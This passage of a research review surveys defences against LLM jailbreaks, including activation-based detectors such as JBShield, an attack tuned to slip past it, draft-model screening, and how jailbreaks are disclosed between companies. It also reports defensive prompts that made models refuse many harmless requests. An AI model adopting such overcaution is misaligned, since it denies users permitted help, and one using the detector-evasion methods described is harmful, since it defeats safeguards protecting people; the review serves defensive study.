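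*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a defence that needs no examples of jailbreaks. One component starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and searches for directions that would move them into a jailbroken state. A second component learns to steer these simulated states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. The two steps alternate, so the simulated attacks keep changing as the defence improves. In tests on three models and six well-known attack families, most attack success rates fell below 5%. But because the simulation begins with harmful requests the model already refuses, it may not cover attacks that look harmless from the start, such as the programming task that Chua and colleagues studied.

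If one mechanism causes most failures, developers could test a defence by suppressing that mechanism directly, then trying attack families and languages left out of training. Other developers could reuse the training method, though each would have to find the direction in its own model. A common set of attacks, like the one behind FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, would be more informative, because a failure on one model would suggest that others are vulnerable too. But an attack that defeated the repaired mechanism could work for most harmful requests, and on every model with the same repair.

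### Attacks tuned to avoid the signal

The main objection to these defences is that if a safeguard depends on one internal signal, attackers can search for prompts that avoid it. This happened to JBShield, a detector that reads a model's activations. It computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers had reported that no attacks succeeded in some tests on Llama 3 8B, including some with tuned suffixes.

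*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested the JBShield detector against a stronger attack that used knowledge of the detector. In the main test, the attack produced prompts for 88 of 100 requests, and 47 of those prompts (53.4%) got harmful help without being flagged. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples gave rates between 43.6% and 64.1%. The main rate was still 30.7% when JBShield also steered the model's activations towards safety.

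The detector was vulnerable because it required both scores to be high, so an attacker had to lower only one. In every successful attack, the other score stayed above its threshold, which was evidence of an attack that the detector's rule did not use.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that measures how closely activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers per prompt. The detector compares them with the usual pattern for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt that fits neither. Its measure of fit is the Mahalanobis distance,

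d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for one kind of prompt, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. If two of the numbers normally rise together, a prompt with one high and one low gets a large distance even when neither value is unusual by itself.

With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the new detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. The researchers then tuned two attacks against the new detector, with full knowledge of how it works. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. A successful attack has to weaken refusal while keeping the activations similar to those of harmless prompts, and these aims conflict. Most searches reached the step limit, though, so a longer search might do better.

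The new detector was less reliable against some ordinary attacks. The table shows the percentage of prompts each detector caught. Each family except the last had 50 prompts.

| Attack family | JBShield | Rebuilt detector |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 97 | 100 |
| Translation into Zulu | 99 | 100 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 91 | 96 |
| Optimised suffixes | 98 | 88 |
| Evolutionary search | 97 | 72 |
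| Rewriting by another model | 77 | 58 |
| Attack tuned against JBShield | About 0 | 100 |

JBShield had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from 30 examples of each attack family and assumes that the defender knows which family to expect. The rebuilt detector had no examples of attacks. Even allowing for that, the rebuilt detector missed 42% of rewritten requests, whose activations look much like those of harmless prompts.

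False alarms are a larger obstacle to using the rebuilt detector in a product. The filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic, compared with the 5% allowed in the detector's tests. With the threshold set to flag 1%, the detector caught only 81% of the prompts tuned against JBShield. All of its tests used Llama 3 8B, so its performance on other models is unknown.

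Measuring more layers doesn't guarantee safety either. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work in which attackers defeated detectors that read thousands of raw activation values. Those attackers could edit the vectors a model receives, which is more access than commercial chatbot users have. A developer who relies on an internal signal should therefore publish results for attacks tuned against the final detector and state how much access and computing time the attackers had.

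### Using one model to protect another

If attacks transfer between models, a developer can try each prompt on a small model before sending it to the main one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "draft" models of 125 million and 135 million parameters. The draft model writes 20 answers to a prompt, and a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judges each one. If the classifier judges more than 15% of them unsafe (at least four of the 20), the prompt never reaches the main model.

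The researchers used this method to protect Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3 medium. Averaged over attacks using optimised suffixes and an evolutionary search, screening with the better draft model missed 32.4% fewer attacks than running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone, and 17.4% fewer than running it on the prompt and the main model's answer together. Blocking an attack took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the main model's full answer could take more than five minutes. Screening with draft models passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as the prompt-only filter, but these prompts were general questions and tasks and did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

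The improvement over the prompt-only filter was 57% for suffixes but less than 8% for the evolutionary search, a difference that is lost in the averages. Prompts from the evolutionary search also transferred to small models much less often, with most rates below 20%. Transfer also depended on the type of harm and the model used for tuning. Prompts about violence that the researchers tuned on Llama or Phi-3 worked on the two draft models 70% to 90% of the time, but those tuned on Qwen often worked less than 20% of the time.

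Screening may work even if the draft and main models share no weakness. One of the draft models, OPT-125M, is a text predictor without refusal training, so it may continue a harmful prompt whether or not the prompt contains a jailbreak. The continuation can still help a classifier, because harm is often easier to see in an answer than in a disguised request. The method's success is therefore weak evidence for a shared cause. Like other small filters, a draft model may fail to decode a request that the main model can read.

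Cai and colleagues discuss attackers who look for prompts that affect only the main model, but did not test such attacks. They expect the search to be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens. This difference would hinder some automated searches but is less of an obstacle to someone who writes attacks in ordinary language.

Similarity between models can also help developers decide which ones to test first. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* compares 82 models from 24 providers by what they write. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector. If a and b are two models' average vectors for the same question, the distance between the models over m questions is

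√((1/m) · Σ ‖a − b‖²)

where the sum runs over the questions. The method predicts a new model's attack success rate from the rates of nearby models, then combines the prediction with the results of a few attacks on the new model itself.

The full test has 2,622 prompts. With ten prompts, the combined method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.84, where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect ranking 1. With 50 prompts, it scored 0.94 and gave 84% of the weight to the direct results, so resemblance to other models helped mainly when there were very few prompts. Harmless questions located a model among the others about as well as typical harmful ones, which suggests that the method detects a general style of answering more than any particular weakness. The method predicts how often a model fails, but not on which prompts.

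Each defensive prompt in the study was a single example of a refused attack, placed before the user's request. These prompts worked best on models similar to the ones the researchers chose them for. When the judge looked for refusal phrases, a prompt chosen for the most similar model cut attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one chosen for a model from the same provider. When the judge was a language model, the reductions were much closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points.

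These defences also made models refuse far more harmless requests. By the refusal-phrase judge, models with the defence selected for them answered 41% of harmless requests, down from 73%. Harmful answers to new attacks fell by about as much as refusals of harmless requests rose. Much of the protection that transferred was probably general caution, which developers could get without knowing about shared weaknesses.

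### If there are a few mechanisms

If a few mechanisms cause these failures, a developer needs a repair for each. HARC, which trains a model to link recognising harm with refusing, weakened several attacks but did much less against the one that disguises a harmful request as a programming task. A developer could combine this kind of training with a filter that checks the model's answers, since the harm in a disguised task may become visible only after the model has carried it out.

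Average success rates can make a partial repair look better than it is. Suppose three mechanisms cause 50%, 30% and 20% of the successful attacks in a benchmark. Repairing the first would halve the benchmark's success rate. But an attacker who can tell which attacks have stopped working would switch to attacks that use the other two, and might succeed almost as often as before.

The tests should therefore use whole groups of attacks that were left out of training, rather than new prompts from familiar groups. As the results for stacked safeguards around Vicuna showed, developers also need to attack the finished combination and count how often it refuses harmless requests.

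Other developers could reuse the training methods and the collections of attacks sorted by mechanism. They would still need to check that each attack works the same way on their own model, because the rewriting attack may have acted differently on Llama and Qwen. A new attack would threaten the requests and models that depend on the mechanism it defeats, but a safeguard that relies on a different signal could still stop it.

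### If each model has its own weaknesses

If most weaknesses are specific to one model, no general repair will fix them. A developer should put more effort into attacking each model before release, watching for misuse afterwards and fixing new failures quickly. A filter built on a separately trained model would also be more useful, because the two models would seldom fail on the same prompt. A successful attack would usually put only one model at risk. Other developers could reuse the methods for finding weaknesses, but few of the repairs.

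Each new model would need its own tests, even if the developer had used the same training recipe before. Judging by the experiments of Chang and colleagues, a short check might be enough if only the order of the safety examples changed, but a new pretraining run or different safety data would require testing with a full set of attacks.

Even an unchanged model needs new tests when a company uses it in a different product. In the study of behavioural resemblance, attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80% across 100 versions of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their system prompts. A company could therefore learn little about its own product from a single published rate for that model.

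Evaluations should also report results for each attack family. The rebuilt version of JBShield caught an average of 90% of prompts across nine standard families, but only 58% of rewritten requests. An attacker who noticed this could use rewritten requests every time. Small samples can hide weaknesses. If a detector catches all 50 prompts from a family, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%, the highest rate that would give a perfect score at least one time in 20.

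A single overall refusal rate would hide the difference between how often Gemma refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses to reveal its instructions, or between Grok 4.5's results in biology and in other domains. Reporting a separate rate for each combination of attack family and harm category would show these differences, but the developer would need enough prompts in each combination to measure its rate.

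### Telling other developers

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the person who finds it needs a way to tell all of them. Otherwise the first company may fix its model and allow the finder to publish while the others are still exposed. The companies would need a common deadline for repairs and enough detail to test their own models. If the weakness comes from a shared mechanism, a description of the technique and a set of training examples would be more useful than one prompt. If weaknesses are specific to each model, the original prompt will seldom be useful to other companies, and they would gain more by sharing test methods.

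*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that current practice falls well short of this. Both authors look for jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. They report that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders a definite way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to join a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. These agreements do not clearly allow researchers to tell other companies about a jailbreak that also works on their models.

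Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is closer to what is needed for shared weaknesses. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

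Companies also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. In March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, but gives no figures for how much they shared or how quickly they fixed the problems.

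The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, are not members, and FAR.AI found serious weaknesses in models from all three. The forum plans to try sharing information with other AI companies. Private exchanges would still leave governments and the public uninformed. An issue brief from the forum (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate tools with different purposes.

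Companies also lack a common way to judge which jailbreaks are urgent. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners. The scale rates each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. None of these criteria measures how many models a jailbreak works on. A technique that works on six companies' models could therefore get the same initial score as one that works on a single model, although assessors may raise that score if they think it understates the danger.

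Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company at once. They base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process, but it works only if developers choose to take part. A period of secrecy would also protect open models less, because their developers cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.
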